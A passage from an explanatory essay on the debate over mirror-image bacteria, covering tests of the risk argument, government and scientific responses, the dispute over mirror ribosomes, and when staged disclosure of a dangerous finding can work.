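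Nobody can test the main claim directly without making the organism the authors want to prevent. But researchers can put ordinary bacteria in mirror-image surroundings, which by symmetry gives the same information as putting mirror bacteria in ordinary surroundings. They have begun using this method to test whether the natural world would poison mirror bacteria. According to Smith, the data so far suggest that it wouldn't, because mirror-image compounds become toxic only at higher concentrations than bacteria normally encounter. Some critics want more experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which the authors had also suggested.

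The authors differ in how sure they are. Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the authors, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that they did not have enough information to estimate the risk definitively. Esvelt told Ornes that no one had meaningfully challenged the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything. This is a little unfair to the people who raised the glycan objection, though they have found only a possible gap in the argument and have not shown that mirror bacteria would be safe.

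Outside criticism has not changed the authors' main conclusion, that nobody should create mirror life without compelling evidence that it is safe. Their important changes of mind came before publication, when most of them went from skepticism to alarm. Smith responds to the remaining uncertainty by arguing that scientists can always resume paused research but can't take back knowledge that turns out to be dangerous.

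### Recommendations and the dispute over ribosomes

The authors had promised to hold public discussions in 2025, and conferences followed in Paris and Manchester. Smith and Ornes report that official and scientific bodies also responded.

| Date | Who responded | Position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nearly 100 people who signed a statement from a meeting on the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference | Nobody should create mirror life if the risks are as bad as they seem |
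| By late 2025 | UK government | Its notes on the subject favor preventing the creation of mirror life |
| By late 2025 | A German biological safety committee | Reaffirmed the key assessments of the risk |
| By late 2025 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells |
| March 2026 | UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Highlighted the risks and noted that progress on mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper |

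These assessments and recommendations are not legally binding, but they appeared quickly for a danger that hardly anyone had discussed in 2023. The Sloan Foundation and other major philanthropies said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

People who had raised the alarm also helped to pay for the discussion of whether it was justified. Smith's organization supported the workshop at the US National Academies where he gave his opening remarks in September 2025. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes a workshop on safety and security that the organization supported along with the National Institutes of Health. These discussions still had some value, since critics could attend and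 publish, but the British and German assessments are better evidence that people outside the original group found the argument convincing.

The main dispute now is over how close researchers may come to creating mirror life. In 2024 the authors recommended preventing anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new restrictions on mirror molecules for medicine, since these molecules can't reproduce. The exemption suited at least one author, Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins. He told BBC Science Focus that mirror life would require both ingredients and a recipe. Chemists can't yet make all the ingredients, and biologists haven't assembled even an ordinary living cell from scratch.

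The article did not mention the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Nobody has made a complete mirror ribosome. Adamala and some others now think researchers should stop before making one, because the steps from there to a living mirror cell could be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently, and he sees a large gap between them and a living organism. Smith says no one really knows how large the gap is, but experiments on ordinary synthetic cells could help to measure it.

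Publication also made it easier to work on defenses. Standard genetic tests rely on enzymes that don't work on mirror DNA, so doctors might not recognize an outbreak. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror life. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says it now openly invites proposals on how to govern mirror bacteria. A student organizer who had no threat model to show skeptical biologists can now give them this one and ask what is wrong with it.

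### When staged disclosure can work

Esvelt and his colleagues disclosed the danger in stages. They consulted a few experts, then a larger group instructed to find mistakes, then governments and funders, before informing the public. This worked largely because the capability was at least a decade away. A few years of private discussion therefore did little harm, and readers with bad intentions could not act on the article soon after it appeared.

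The secrecy also did not have to be perfect. If each of the 38 authors had a 99% chance of keeping quiet, Conjecture's formula gives a 68% chance that all of them would (0.99^38), without counting the many officials they briefed. But they intended to publish anyway, so a leak would have been far less harmful than the leak of a weapon design. It would mainly have kept them from presenting their warning carefully. Smith had worried that people would dismiss the warning as science fiction, and an early leak could have made this more likely.

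It also helped that scientists would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria. Smith contrasts them with AI and nuclear technology, which have enormous potential benefits as well as risks. He expects no strong commercial pressure to make mirror life, since chemists can produce many useful mirror molecules without it. The people most interested in building it were also few enough to consult, and many changed their minds.

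These conditions are much harder to meet when a danger is closer. If an attacker could already carry out a plan, t is close to 1 and a new norm can hardly reduce it, so the extra attention mostly adds risk. Publication can still make sense if defenders can act on the warning, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced. Publishing an insight that makes AI more powerful is harder to justify, because many companies could immediately use it and profit.

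Acting early also leaves a safety margin in case someone ignores the rules. Smith cites human germline editing, which changes genes that a person's children can inherit. Someone did this despite a norm against it, and Smith concludes that a norm is not enough if it lets people work right up to the forbidden step. Governments can still set the limit for mirror life research several steps earlier.

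Mirror bacteria may be closer than the article suggested. Smith says most synthetic biologists in the field expect them to be 10 to 30 years away, but George Church, another co-author, thinks they might arrive within a couple of years. People have estimated that $500 million to $1 billion would be enough to make them. Advanced AI could speed up the work, although Smith expects slow trial and error in the laboratory to limit its effect.

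Mirror-life researchers may also face a harder decision about publishing in the future. Esvelt thinks the main uncertainty is now which kind of mirror bacterium would do the most damage, rather than whether mirror life is dangerous. The reasons for publishing the general warning would not justify publishing which kind is most damaging. That information would be very useful to an attacker, but a scientist who has already agreed not to build any mirror bacterium doesn't need it.
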